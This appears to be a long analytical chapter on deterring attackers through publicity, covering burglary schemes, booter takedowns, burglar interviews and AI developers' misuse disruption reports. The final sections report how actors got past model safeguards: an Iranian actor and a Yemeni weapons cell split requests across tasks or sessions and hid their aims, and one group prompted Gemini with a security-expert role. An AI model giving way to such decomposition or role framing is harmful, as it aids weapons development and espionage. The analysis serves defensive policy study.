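Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *The role of publicity in crime prevention*, looked for early falls in burglary across 42 schemes that the British government funded to reduce it, half in northern England and half in the Midlands. The northern schemes covered an average of about 4,000 households each. Most started between April and June 1999 and ran for about two years, with measures such as better locks, gates across alleys and neighborhood watch groups.

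For each quarter, the researchers divided burglary in the scheme's area by burglary in the rest of the police force's territory, which removes changes that affected the whole region. In the quarter before the schemes started, this ratio was significantly lower than its average over the previous seven quarters and about the same as in the eight quarters that followed. By this measure, almost all of the improvement came before the schemes began.

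Bowers and Johnson tested several other explanations. There was no similar dip a year earlier, which counts against a seasonal effect. The result held when they used each scheme's own starting date instead of a common one. For the northern schemes, they also had detailed records of when workers fitted locks and carried out surveys, so an unnoticed early start is unlikely. They found no sign in the figures that the police had exaggerated burglary while applying for the money.

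Their reason for rejecting regression to the mean, that the ratio was high and stable until the quarter before the start, is less convincing. The program was meant for the areas with the worst burglary, and it invited applications in November 1998. Areas chosen for their earlier figures would have high burglary throughout the earlier period and then improve in early 1999, even if no burglar had heard of the schemes. A comparison with equally bad areas that received no money could have settled the question, but a comparison with the rest of a police force's territory can't, because that territory includes many quieter places.

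The timing of the publicity also fits their explanation poorly. Only five of the 21 northern schemes had formal publicity before their official start, and publicity peaked in the last three months of 1999, about half a year after most schemes began. Word of mouth could have reached burglars sooner, but the researchers had no measure of it. They consider publicity the most likely cause of the early fall in burglary, and it may be, but their data cannot show this.

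The cause of the early fall in burglary makes a large difference to the estimated benefit. Bowers and Johnson value each burglary at £2,300 and, by the usual method, put the benefit of the northern schemes at £2.9 million, which implies about 1,260 burglaries prevented. If they leave the last quarter out of the "before" period and credit the schemes with the fall in that quarter, the benefit rises to £4.5 million, or about 1,950 burglaries. This correction is right if publicity caused the fall, but if regression to the mean caused it, the correction credits the schemes with preventing burglaries that would not have happened anyway.

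### Separating publicity from the measures

All 21 northern schemes used publicity, from newspaper articles and leaflets to Christmas cards for known offenders. In a statistical model covering 18 quarters, burglary was lower when there was more publicity, after allowing for burglary in the surrounding police district, and when more agencies took part. Spending per household made no significant difference.

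Twelve of the 21 schemes ran a publicity campaign as a measure in its own right, at an average cost of £17,900, compared with £24,698 for all types of measure. Bowers and Johnson point out that four of the five most cost-effective schemes had such a campaign, though about three would be expected by chance. Schemes that spent more on advertising prevented more burglaries on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

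Publicity also coincided with other things that might reduce burglary. Schemes with their own campaigns scored higher on almost every rating of how well they were run. The researchers counted surveys of residents as publicity, even those used to find houses that needed better locks, so more publicity partly meant more practical prevention work. Some campaigns advertised earlier successes, so in those cases burglary fell before the publicity. Since publicity always accompanied other measures, the study cannot show how much it would have achieved alone, and Bowers and Johnson call for experiments to measure this. Earlier research is often weaker. According to *Summary Table of Previous Publicity Efforts*, many campaigns had no built-in evaluation and relied on anecdotes.

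The effect of publicity is easier to judge when the publicity comes at a different time from the measure. Gloria Laycock studied a scheme in which residents marked their property to make it harder to sell if stolen. Burglary fell in the first year and then began to rise again. In June of the second year, the publication of the first year's results drew television crews and national newspapers, and burglary dropped almost to zero for the rest of the year.

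Police in Stockton, in northeastern England, put out decoy cars to catch thieves and publicized them only later. Vehicle crime was already slightly lower there than in the rest of the force's area, and the gap widened when the publicity began. Smith and colleagues warn against concluding that the publicity was more effective than the decoys, because the earlier arrests may have made the publicity believable.

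Bowers and Johnson also describe a British study by Corbett and Simon (1999) of signs warning of speed cameras where there were none. About half of the drivers surveyed said that they had slowed down because they thought they were more likely to be caught. They may have exaggerated how much they slowed down. Some of the signs' effect probably came from the real cameras that drivers had seen on other roads.

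### The decay of police crackdowns

If publicity can reduce crime before a measure starts, its effects might also continue after the measure ends. The best-known evidence comes from Lawrence Sherman's 1990 review of 18 case studies of police crackdowns. Fifteen showed an initial deterrent effect. In most of the longer crackdowns, the effect soon began to fade, sometimes even when police kept up their presence or increased penalties. But in all five cases with data from after the crackdown, some deterrence remained, and in two it lasted longer than the crackdown had.

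Sherman suggests that deterrence decays because the police gradually relax and offenders gradually learn that the risk of arrest is lower than they had thought. Those who have stopped offending don't learn this, which may be why some deterrence outlasts the police presence.

In the running example, suppose publicity makes attackers 95 percent sure that the police have protected every target in a district, when they have protected none. The attackers stay away, so they see nothing that would correct their belief. Then somebody who missed the publicity attacks and succeeds. Success is four times as likely against an unprotected target, so an attacker who hears about the attack lowers his belief from 95 to 82.6 percent, just below the 83.3 percent (5/6) needed to deter him. If he had been 99 percent sure, it would have taken three successes to bring him below that threshold. A false belief can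 therefore last a long time if few people test it or if they keep the results to themselves.

A police force can use both findings by keeping its crackdowns short and moving them around. If the effect of a month's crackdown lasts another month, one team could in principle cover two districts by alternating between them. This would work less well if offenders learned the pattern, as drivers did with the checkpoints in Rajasthan.

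### Police advertisements about denial-of-service attacks

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Services called booters sell these attacks for about $10 to $20 a month, and many of the victims are online gamers. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency used Google advertisements to warn people in the United Kingdom who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal.

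*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared attacks on British and American victims. The attack data came from a network of honeypots that imitated the poorly configured machines many booters use to amplify their traffic. The table gives the slope of the trend in weekly attacks, with each country's June 2016 level set to 100.

| Period | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
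| January to December 2017 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| While the advertisements ran | −0.1 | 6.8 |

Attacks also kept rising in France, Germany, the Netherlands, Russia and Poland, at least until the police closed a large booter in April 2018. In Britain they stayed flat until August, about two months after the advertisements ended, and then jumped and began to grow again.

The comparison with other countries makes a worldwide cause unlikely, but another event in Britain could have caused the pause. Just before the campaign began, a British court sentenced a 19-year-old for his part in a booter called vDOS. Collier and colleagues estimate that attacks on British victims were 20 percent below their expected level for three weeks after the sentencing. That drop was too short to explain a pause of more than seven months. The study also covers only one campaign in one country, and its data record the locations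 of victims but not of attackers. The researchers assume that the two are usually in the same country, since earlier work found that the time zone affects when attacks peak.

The advertisements were truthful and didn't claim that the police were watching anyone. Collier and colleagues think they worked by contradicting a common belief among booter users that the attacks are harmless and practically legal. They also think the campaign mainly kept new people from starting and may have had little effect on existing users. This could explain why growth returned even though the message was still true, since people who began searching for booters in July saw no warning.

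### Taking booters offline

The same study also examined the effects of arrests, court cases and takedowns, in which the police seize or close a service. It estimated the expected number of weekly attacks from the trend and the time of year, then looked for periods with far fewer attacks than expected. It found five, each beginning around the time of a widely reported event.

| Event | Average shortfall in attacks worldwide | Duration |
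|---|---|---|
| A large hacking forum closes its section for booters, October 2016 | 30 percent | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing in the vDOS case, December 2017 | 24 percent | 3 weeks |
| Police close Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21 percent | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing of a creator of the Mirai attack software, October 2018 | 40 percent | 8 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 booter domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32 percent | 10 weeks |

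The researchers started from the falls and then looked for events to match them, so some of the matches may be coincidences. They say that unknown factors could be responsible. Other court cases in the same period had no detectable effect, and the researchers conclude that publicity about sentences has no consistent effect. Closing several services or shopfronts at once had longer effects, but it also made booters harder to find, so it is weaker evidence that publicity works than the advertisements are.

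*DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), by Daniel Kopp and colleagues, examined the FBI's seizures using traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers. It found only a temporary reduction, and one booter soon returned at a new address. Collier and colleagues suggest that Kopp's estimate was smaller than theirs because it used only four months of data and didn't adjust for seasonal changes. Attacks normally increase around Christmas, so an unchanged number in late December could still mean that the seizures had prevented some.

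A follow-up, *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2021), added interviews with police and booter operators. It again found that arrests and sentences had little lasting effect, that takedowns reduced attacks and changed the market, and that attacks stopped growing in Britain during the advertisements. Both studies cover the same campaign, so they don't show whether another one would work as well.

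A larger international operation followed in December 2022 and May 2023, when police seized about 60 domains. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied it using visits to the seized websites, millions of attack records and conversations among users. FastNetMon's *Cambridge study examines global law enforcement efforts against DDoS-for-hire services* (2025) summarizes one of the main findings as fast recovery but lasting disruption, which suggests that a takedown can continue to disrupt the market after the sites return.

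### How long publicity can replace protection

Smith and colleagues imagine a crime prevention scheme that exists only as publicity and so costs almost nothing. False announcements would reduce crime before the scheme's supposed start, and lingering fear would keep it down after the supposed end. For example, the police could announce that they were using the most frequently stolen models as decoy cars. Thieves would then have reason to fear the cars that are easiest to steal. The police could run a few real operations and test how rarely they needed to repeat them.

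The evidence supports a more modest version of this idea, because none of the cases shows that an invented scheme can reduce total crime for long. The early drop in burglary under the English schemes appeared in a single quarter, real measures followed, and publicity may not have caused it. The pause in British attacks outlasted the advertisements by about two months. The signs with staring eyes at Newcastle University kept their effect for a year without any new surveillance, but thefts rose at the other bicycle racks. A defender who has only publicity should probably plan for the effect to last weeks or a few months, and less if offenders can easily test the claim and talk to each other.

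Smith and colleagues note that general publicity campaigns against crime have usually achieved little, and they expect more from news of a specific action in a specific place. Such news is also easier to check, especially if it is about something visible, such as a gate across an alley.

They acknowledge that their proposal requires the police to lie or exaggerate, and argue that this is justified because the public would prefer the stronger policing that the lie describes. That is doubtful, since citizens who want more patrols may not be satisfied with a false report of them. Bowers and Johnson suggest creating uncertainty without inventing anything, by publicizing a real scheme but not saying exactly where or when it operates. A police force with a few decoy cars could truthfully announce that it uses them and keep the models, streets and dates secret. It would have to keep using them,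 because thieves who ignored the announcement would be the first to notice if it stopped.

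## What offenders know and believe about defenses

An announcement about decoy cars deters a thief only if he hears it, believes it and changes his plans. Models of disclosure usually assume that the attacker notices the defender's signal and draws the right conclusion from it, but in practice each step can fail. For example, if 80 percent of burglars notice an alarm sign, half of those believe it and 60 percent of those who believe it go elsewhere, the sign turns away only 24 percent of burglars.

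Criminologists have asked burglars what they believe about defenses, because theft records, such as those on hidden car trackers, show only what thieves did.

### Three groups of burglars

*Snowball's Chance in Hell* (Wright, Decker and colleagues, 1992) describes how the researchers found and interviewed 105 active burglars in St. Louis. They found the first burglars through an ex-offender who still had contacts among criminals, rather than through the police or probation officers, and those burglars introduced them to others. Seventy of the burglars took the researchers to the site of a recent burglary and reconstructed it in detail.

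For *Residential Burglary*, Cromwell, Olson and Avary studied 30 active burglars in a Texas city, each of whom admitted to at least two burglaries a month. Criminal justice agencies referred the first three, who then recruited others for a fee. All 30 used illegal drugs. The researchers interviewed them, then drove them to houses that they or others in the group had burgled and to houses that the burglars considered too risky.

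*Understanding Decisions to Burglarize from the Offender's Perspective* (2012), the largest of the three studies, is a survey of prisoners in Kentucky, North Carolina and Ohio. Blevins, Kuhns and Lee invited 1,513 people serving time for burglary, most of them chosen at random, and 422 filled in the questionnaire. An alarm industry foundation paid for the study, according to UNC Charlotte's *Researcher Expands Knowledge of What Motivates, Deters Burglars* (2013).

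| | St. Louis | Texas | Prisoners in three states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 105 | 30 | 422 |
| Put off by an alarm | Almost three in four, at least sometimes | Over 90 percent | 60 percent |
| Put off by a sign | No figure | About 75 percent | 25 percent |
| Avoid occupied homes | Almost nine in ten, always | Over 90 percent | No comparable figure |

The 60 percent in the last column is a share of all 422 prisoners, including 71 who did not answer the question. Of those who answered, 73 percent preferred to avoid a building with an alarm. The three studies therefore agree more closely about alarms than they appear to in the table.

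### What burglars notice

Many burglars do little research. In the prison survey, 41 percent said they usually decided to burgle on the spur of the moment, and only 12 percent said they usually planned their burglaries. Just over a third had collected information about a target beforehand. In Texas, Cromwell and colleagues reconstructed burglaries and found that in more than 75 percent the burglars had taken advantage of an opportunity, such as passing an open garage with nobody around. An earlier English study by Bennett and Wright classed only 7 percent of burglars as opportunists, but it counted only those who acted on the spot, while the Texas figure includes burglars who went out looking for an easy target.

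A burglar who decides on the spot can respond only to what he sees. Most of the prisoners said they considered alarms and outdoor cameras when choosing a target, but fewer than a third considered neighborhood watch signs or signs warning of a dog. In NBC New York's *I-Team* survey of convicted burglars, 46 percent said they tried to find out whether a home had an alarm, and 44 percent looked for cameras.

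Some burglars also learn things that owners would rather hide. The Texas burglars got information from maids, gardeners and the dealers who bought their stolen goods. One worked on a roof long enough to learn when almost everybody on the street left home, and came back two weeks later to burgle nearly every house. Another took a job installing alarms to learn how to disarm them. An owner who hides her security from passers-by may still have revealed it to the people who work in her house.

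Burglars seem to know less about general policies, such as how often the police catch offenders. About half of the prisoners knew that police sometimes respond to an alarm only after somebody has verified it, and about half of those, or roughly a quarter of all the prisoners, took this into account.

The general public knows even less about punishment. For *The Missing Link in General Deterrence Research* (2005), Gary Kleck and three coauthors surveyed 1,500 residents of 54 large urban counties. They compared residents' beliefs about the certainty, severity and speed of punishment with the actual levels in their counties, and found essentially no relationship. If potential offenders are equally uninformed, a county that doubles its arrest rate without publicizing it is unlikely to deter anyone who hasn't been arrested. Active offenders may be better informed than the average resident, since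 they have more reason to pay attention.

The theory of commitment assumes that the attacker observes the probabilities in the defender's policy, which is a problem because probabilities are hard to observe. A burglar can see an alarm box on a wall, but he would have to watch for a long time to learn how often a patrol passes. Just under a third of the prisoners said that they spent time watching a place beforehand. In the survey by NBC New York, 62 percent said they did so at least sometimes, but about half wanted to learn when residents and neighbors would be out, which takes less watching than estimating a probability.

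### Whether they believe it

Richard, an experienced Texas burglar, avoided houses with alarm signs. "Maybe they're bluffing, maybe they ain't," he said. Plenty of houses had no alarms, so he saw no reason to take the chance.

His reasoning is sound, and it shows how a sign can work even if burglars only half believe it. The attacker in the running example has one target and stays away only if he thinks the chance of protection is above 5/6. Suppose he can choose between two houses. He thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the house with a sign is protected and a 10 percent chance that the one without a sign is. He expects to gain 20 from the first and 44 from the second, so he chooses the second. If every house had a sign that he trusted no more than this one, he would attack anyway. A doubtful sign can therefore protect one owner by diverting the attacker to her neighbor. The signs with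 staring eyes at Newcastle University's bicycle racks seem to have diverted thieves in the same way.

Richard also treated the absence of a sign as evidence that there was no alarm. This is the inference behind unraveling, in which attackers read silence as weakness. At least some burglars appear to reason this way, though one burglar's remark can't show how common this reasoning is.

Signs were much less effective in the prison survey. From a list of things that would stop them from burgling a particular place, 53 percent of prisoners chose an alarm but only 25 percent chose a security sign. Some prisoners may have thought that signs were often false. But "security sign" is vague, and people ticking boxes on a long list tend to skip some that apply to them. The Texas interviews also date from around 1990, when alarm signs may have been rarer and more believable.

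None of the studies counted how many burglars check for fakes. None of the 72 questions in the prison questionnaire is about false signs or dummy alarms. Blevins and colleagues report that 83 percent of burglars would try to find out whether there was an alarm before attempting a burglary. But the question was how often they *could* find out, so the figure may measure ability rather than effort. Even a burglar who looks for an alarm box may be unable to tell a real one from an empty case.

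Burglars make a serious effort to check whether anyone is home. The Texas burglars knocked and asked for somebody who didn't live there, or pretended their car had broken down. Some found the owner's telephone number, called it from elsewhere and returned to hear whether the phone was still ringing. One woman carried her two-year-old to the door and asked for a glass of water for the child. Once inside, most of the St. Louis burglars began by making sure they were alone, either by running through the rooms or by standing still and listening, according to *Searching a Dwelling* (Wright, 2001).

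Cromwell and colleagues describe this as reasoning by contradiction. The burglar assumes that neighbors will see and report him, that somebody is home and that the house is hard to enter. He then looks for evidence against each assumption, and goes ahead only if he finds it for all three. An owner therefore only has to avoid showing that she is away. Here silence protects her, which is the opposite of what Richard inferred from the absence of an alarm sign.

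This makes it easier to bluff about being home, but burglars often test such bluffs. The Texas burglars suggested ways to make an empty house look occupied, such as putting lights and a television on timers. Cromwell and colleagues recommend these measures but did not test them. The burglars also recognized careless bluffs, and took a porch light left on all day as a sign that the owner was away.

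### How beliefs change with experience

A burglar's own record also affects his estimate of the risk of arrest. *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime* (Robert Apel, 2013) reviews research on this. People who are arrested tend to raise their estimate, while those who offend without being caught tend to lower it, roughly as Bayes' rule requires.

Deterrence is hard to maintain among active offenders because most burglaries don't end in arrest, and offenders learn from this. In the St. Louis sample, 44 of the 105 burglars had never been arrested for burglary. These 44 offended more often than the others and had committed more burglaries in their lives. Their success may have taught them that the risk was low, or they may have been more skilled. In Texas, the prospect of future punishment had little effect except on some burglars who had already been to prison.

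Offenders may respond to how uncertain they are about a risk as well as to its size. Suppose one thief is sure that his chance of arrest is 10 percent, and another thinks it could be anywhere from zero to 20. The attacker in the running example would treat these beliefs as identical, because he considers only the average. But in *On Ambiguity in Perceptions of Risk* (2011), Thomas Loughran, Raymond Paternoster and their coauthors found that uncertainty about the risk did affect deterrence. For crimes in which the offender doesn't face a victim, it increased deterrence when the perceived risk was low but reduced it when the perceived risk was high.

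If this holds generally, a police force should publish its success rate if it catches most thieves and be vague about it if it catches few. Lazear, by contrast, recommends that police announce their locations when offenders are hard to deter. His model leaves out any dislike of ambiguity, and the study of ambiguity did not test announcements about particular places, so a police force can't simply apply both.

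### Whether they act on it

Burglars sometimes enter a building even when they believe it has an alarm. Half of the prisoners said they would never go ahead after learning that their chosen target had an alarm, 37 percent said they sometimes would, and 13 percent said they always would. Only a fifth ever tried to disarm an alarm. Several Texas burglars boasted that they could, but almost all admitted when questioned that they did not know how.

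Some burglars had good reason to ignore alarms. One Texas burglar said she never spent more than 10 minutes in a house, while the police took 15 to 20 minutes to respond. She believed the alarm was real but thought, probably correctly, that it would not get her caught. A faster police response might have changed her mind, but a more convincing sign would not have. Two others took an alarm as a clue that the house held something worth stealing, as did a few of the St. Louis burglars. This supports the idea that visible protection can attract thieves by revealing wealth.

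Other burglars hardly weigh the risk at all. In the prison survey, 73 percent had at some time used drugs or alcohol during a burglary, and just under half said they thought about getting caught while committing one. Cromwell and colleagues found that even burglars who used drugs paid attention to immediate dangers such as a neighbor or a dog, but gave little thought to distant ones such as a prison sentence. The models can account for this by giving later punishment less weight, but the threat of a long sentence may deter these burglars less than a defender expects.

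Cromwell and colleagues found numerous cases in which a neighbor, a dog or an alarm had interrupted a planned burglary. As often as not, the burglar then borrowed money, shoplifted or sold something he owned instead of breaking into another house. Shoplifting is still a crime, but these cases suggest that deflection to other houses is far from complete.

Some evidence suggests that alarms change what burglars do, not only what they say. Cromwell and colleagues cite an experiment by the police in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, with 100 matched pairs of businesses and schools that burglars had already targeted. One building in each pair got an alarm connected to the police station. Attempted burglaries fell by 55 percent in those buildings and by 8 percent in the others. The experiment does not show how burglars learned of the alarms, and arrests may have accounted for part of the fall.

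### What they say and what they do

The Texas study compared what burglars said in interviews with how they reacted outside houses. About 30 percent said in interviews that dogs did not deter them, but on the drives the sight or sound of a dog almost always made them reject a house. Most also said at first that locks did not matter, yet they preferred houses without a deadbolt when they had a choice. Burglars who want to seem tough may therefore understate in interviews how well defenses work.

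The burglars also exaggerated how carefully they planned. In the first interview, many described a textbook burglary, but most of the houses they had actually burgled were easy opportunities. Cromwell and colleagues call this retrospective rationalism, meaning that people remember their actions as more deliberate than they were. A questionnaire that asks prisoners to list everything they consider before a burglary is particularly prone to this error. Their answers may overstate how many signals they notice and understate how much a barking dog frightens them.

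Researchers can avoid some of these problems by giving burglars a choice and watching what they do. Bennett and Wright showed convicted burglars photographs of houses that differed in features such as alarms, locks and signs of occupancy. Alarms had the most influence on whether the burglars judged a house suitable.

Later researchers replaced photographs with simulations. For *Learning on the Job* (2019), Claire Nee, Jean-Louis van Gelder and colleagues asked imprisoned burglars, other prisoners and people without a criminal record to burgle a virtual neighborhood. The imprisoned burglars searched more efficiently than the other two groups and took fewer but more valuable items. In another virtual study, *Mere Presence of Informal Guardians Deters Burglars* (2021), Iris van Sintemaartensdijk led a team including van Gelder and Nee that found a resident's presence on the street was enough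 to discourage burglars.

These experiments can change one feature and keep everything else the same, which interviews cannot do. Burglars' skill in the virtual houses also suggests that they took the task seriously. But participants don't risk prison, so they may ignore an alarm that would frighten them in real life. Researchers could use the same method to test whether burglars can tell real alarms from dummies.

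### Who is missing from the samples

Only 26 of the 105 St. Louis burglars had been convicted of burglary, so a prison survey would probably have missed most of them. Blevins and colleagues acknowledge that burglars who avoid arrest may plan more and look for different things. If they are better at spotting a false sign or beating an alarm, prison surveys overstate how well these defenses work.

All three studies miss people whom defenses have deterred completely. Suppose alarms persuade 60 of 100 would-be burglars never to start. Researchers can interview only the other 40. If half of those ignore alarms, the researchers will report that alarms deter 50 percent of burglars, when alarms actually deter 80 percent of the original 100. This error makes defenses look weaker than they are, and a better sample of active burglars would not remove it.

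The prison survey's low response rate adds some uncertainty. Blevins and colleagues see little reason to think the 72 percent who did not take part differed from those who did, since many had work or classes at the time, but they had no data to test this. The alarm industry's funding is another reason for caution, although the results for alarms are close to those of the other two studies, one of which had a grant from the National Institute of Justice.

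### From burglars to terrorists and hackers

The interviews support the assumption that attackers compare targets and respond to visible protection. They give much less support to the idea that attackers know the defender's probabilities or work out what each type of defender would do. Burglars usually make simpler inferences, such as "no sign, no alarm". Models that assume limited reasoning, like Crawford's, therefore seem to describe burglars better than models that assume perfect reasoning.

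A burglar can use simple rules to choose a house because he needs only a satisfactory one, and there is usually another nearby. Cromwell and colleagues found that burglars assumed almost every house held something worth stealing and spent most of their effort judging the risk. A terrorist who wants to hit a particular embassy can't switch targets as easily. He has more reason to study its defenses for weeks, and a guard who may be a bluff will not make him choose another target. If he expects to die in the attack, an alarm that brings the police in 15 minutes may not matter to him either.

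Like burglars, hackers have many possible targets, and those who scan the internet for any vulnerable machine may also move on at the first sign of trouble. But hackers can test thousands of systems from another country at little risk, while a burglar has to walk up to each house, so hackers are more likely to discover that a claimed defense doesn't exist. Hackers who use AI systems also leave logs of what they tried, which researchers can read without relying on the hackers' memories.

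## Public reports on disrupted attacks and AI misuse

A company that catches someone misusing its AI system can close the account quietly or tell the public what happened. A disruption report is a public description of an attack or misuse, written by the party that stopped it. It truthfully discloses a defense and, unlike an alarm sign, includes evidence that the defense has worked at least once.

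A disruption report can contain several kinds of information.

| What the report reveals | How it may help defenders | How it may help attackers |
|---|---|---|
| That detection works | Other attackers may give up | They learn what kind of activity the defender notices |
| Who the attacker is | Governments can punish him, and companies can refuse to serve him | He learns how much the defender knows about him |
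| Technical traces, such as his internet addresses | Others can block them, so he has to replace them | He learns which ones to replace |
| His methods | Others can watch for them | Other attackers can copy them or avoid his mistakes |

Once the company closes an attacker's account, he usually knows it has caught him. The effects of closing the account are therefore separate from those of publishing the case, though the two are easy to confuse.

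### Why a few catches may not deter

Suppose the attacker in the running example thinks there is a 75 percent chance that his target is protected, which is low enough that he is willing to attack. He then reads that somebody else attacked it and failed. Failure is four times as likely against a protected target as against an unprotected one. If this was the only attempt, his estimate rises to 92 percent and he stays away.

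But suppose there were ten attempts and the defender publicizes only a failed one. Even if the target were unprotected, at least one attempt would fail 89 percent of the time. The news therefore raises the attacker's belief that the target is protected only to 77 percent, and he attacks.

The defender would be more convincing if she published the share of attempts she stops, but she can't calculate it because she can't count the attempts she misses. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. That count shows that Anthropic catches many people, but not how many it misses.

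### Mandiant's report on APT1

In February 2013, the American security firm Mandiant exposed a hacking group it called APT1. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", a term for skilled groups that stay in victims' networks for a long time.) Mandiant's *APT1 Report* (2013) traced the group to four large networks in Shanghai and analyzed its attacks on nearly 150 victims over seven years. It also described the group's methods and the online personas of three members. Mandiant identified the group as a unit of the Chinese army, but the Chinese government denied this.

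Mandiant also released more than 3,000 technical traces, including domain names, internet addresses and digital fingerprints of malicious files. Other organizations could search their own networks for these. According to Dark Reading's *One Year Later*, critics complained that Mandiant had revealed specific signatures of the attackers' tools and methods, and had done so for publicity.

After Mandiant's report exposed APT1, the group stopped most of its activities and began to change its infrastructure, according to Mandiant executives cited in Softpedia's *Chinese Hackers Start Cleaning Their Tracks After Mandiant Report*. But three months after the exposure, it was back at about 70 percent of its earlier capacity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mandiant*. Help Net Security's *APT1 is back, attacks many of the initial U.S. corporate targets* reports that many of its new targets were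 organizations it had attacked before.

Observers disagreed about how much the group had changed. Mandiant said the group had abandoned the vast majority of the exposed infrastructure, according to CRN's *Mandiant*, and was looking for other tools, according to SecurityWeek's *China's APT1 Changing Tactics, Rebuilding*. SecurityWeek's *China's APT1 Still Operating Same Modus Operandi* reports that researchers at another firm, Cyber Squared, found the same tactics as before. Both firms could be right, because a group can rent new servers and use them in the same way.

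The lull might instead have been due to the Chinese New Year, which came shortly before the exposure. Mandiant later compared APT1's activity in 2013 with the previous three years, which should reveal a regular holiday lull. It did the same for APT12, a second Chinese group that had reportedly hacked the *New York Times*. According to SiliconANGLE (2014), Mandiant concluded that both groups had reacted to their exposure.

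Other hacking groups provide a rough comparison. Mandiant described APT1 as one of more than 20 such groups and said its report did not directly affect the others. A general decline in hacking is therefore an unlikely explanation for APT1's lull. The other groups could also read the report and apparently carried on, which is evidence against wider deterrence.

However, Mandiant measured the groups' activity by counting sessions between their control servers and victims' computers. A group that moved to servers Mandiant couldn't observe would drop out of this count even if it remained just as active. Mandiant also had an interest in showing that its report had worked.

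Publicly naming a group doesn't necessarily stop it in the long run either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes two actors that earlier publicity had not stopped. Journalists exposed the surveillance products of a company called S2T in 2023, and in June 2026 Anthropic banned an account being used to build a similar product, apparently by or for S2T. Anthropic also caught a Russian espionage actor that public reports had already linked to the group Midnight Blizzard. Exposure may have made their work harder, but we can't tell how much from these cases.

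### When rebuilding becomes cheap

APT1 had to replace servers and domains after Mandiant exposed them. If a defender published a group's traces once a year, a group that needed three months to rebuild would lose a quarter of its working time, while one that could rebuild in a day would lose less than 0.3 percent.

The Russian actor had automated part of this work. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, changed the malware until it was no longer detected. Anthropic thinks capable attackers may now be able, at least in theory, to get around a new detection faster than defenders can develop the next one.

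If so, lists of technical traces will lose value faster than descriptions of what attackers are trying to do. A description of a method stays useful as long as attackers use the method, but it is also the part of a report that other attackers can copy.

### What AI developers publish and withhold

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers cases it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas from hacking and fraud to weapons development. For most cases, it describes the actor's aims and targets, how the actor used Claude and how Anthropic responded, often with technical traces. It also includes failures. For example, Claude refused nine in ten of one Iranian actor's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the actor split the work into smaller tasks.

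Anthropic says it publishes these reports because it believes it has a responsibility to disclose misuse, and because it hopes to help other developers recognize similar patterns and give governments a clearer view of new threats. It also says the cases are the most notable ones rather than typical misuse, so readers can't use them to estimate how common each kind of misuse is.

Anthropic withholds more in the cases involving biology, where it does not name the research institutions, their countries, the biological agents or the techniques. The people involved are working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm, so naming them could hurt innocent people. In a case about deceptive dating apps, it described how the apps evaded the app stores' reviews and published some of the operator's domains and addresses. But it gave some details, such as the publishers' identities,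 directly to Apple and Google, which run the stores and can act on them.

In July 2026, Microsoft's Threat Intelligence team published a report on a method of attacking hotel guests through hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic later found that the Russian actor had used this method. The two companies' accounts together show more of the operation than either one does.

OpenAI has published threat reports since 2024. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) notes that attackers usually combine AI with other tools, such as websites and social media accounts, and may use different AI models at different stages. One developer may therefore see only a small part of an attack. In the June 2025 edition, OpenAI says it shares its findings to enable stronger defenses across the internet.

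Google Cloud has published details of how attackers prompt its Gemini models. For example, it reported that a group it calls UNC2814 had told Gemini to act as a security expert. Publishing such details can help other developers spot the same approach, but it also shows attackers what Google has noticed.

Defenders can also warn each other privately. OpenAI told Anthropic about a banned actor who had returned to OpenAI's platform, and the tip led Anthropic to a network of fake grassroots posts in Kenya. A private warning can contain more detail because attackers don't see it. Publication helps defenders that private warnings don't reach, such as small companies and researchers in other countries. A developer deciding whether to publish should therefore weigh only this extra benefit, rather than the total value of sharing information, against what attackers might learn.

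### Possible imitation of a 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic published an account of GTG-1002, a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign. According to AI Magazine's *AI's autonomous cyber offensive* (2026), the attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to carry out complex hacking tasks, not just to get advice. By September 2026, Anthropic had found attackers working this way in every class it investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

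Some attackers may have copied the campaign after reading about it. But anyone can download attack programs such as PentAGI, which provide much of the same machinery. Many attackers could have had the idea independently as models improved. Anthropic may also have found more such attacks because it had learned what to look for.

A better test would compare attack methods that Anthropic described with similar ones it kept private. If attackers were learning from its reports, the published methods should have spread faster.

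Attackers do learn from some public security information. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, found that a French-speaking hacker had used AI to collect public research on a serious software flaw called React2Shell and turn published sample code into a system for stealing passwords and keys. His list of targets contained 9,180 computers, and he collected data from 54. The research he collected described the flaw in enough detail for others to reproduce it, but a disruption report does not have to include that detail.

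### The weapons cell in Yemen

Anthropic's 2026 account of a weapons cell in northern Yemen shows that a ban can achieve little if it comes late. The cell was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometers, and a third family of missiles. It used Claude Code in place of human software engineers, with one copy writing guidance software, another doing research and a third reviewing the code.

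Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests. Others got through because the cell hid its aims and split the work across sessions. The cell test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon.

Anthropic banned the accounts and shared information with governments and companies. In this part of its report, "disrupted" means that Anthropic banned every account it could link to an actor, which it says shut down the whole operation. But it also has evidence that the Yemeni cell had already built simulation tools that work offline without Claude, so the ban could not undo the help the cell had already received.

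In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design a mass surveillance system for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned him, but the system runs on local computers with a local AI model, so the ban did not stop its use.

The National identifies the Yemeni cell as the Houthis, though Anthropic does not. The National also interviewed David Reis of Alice, an AI security company, who welcomed the publication but warned that investigators lose track of a system once its makers take it offline. If Anthropic never sees the cell again, the cell may have given up, moved its work offline or become better at hiding.

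### Banned actors who came back

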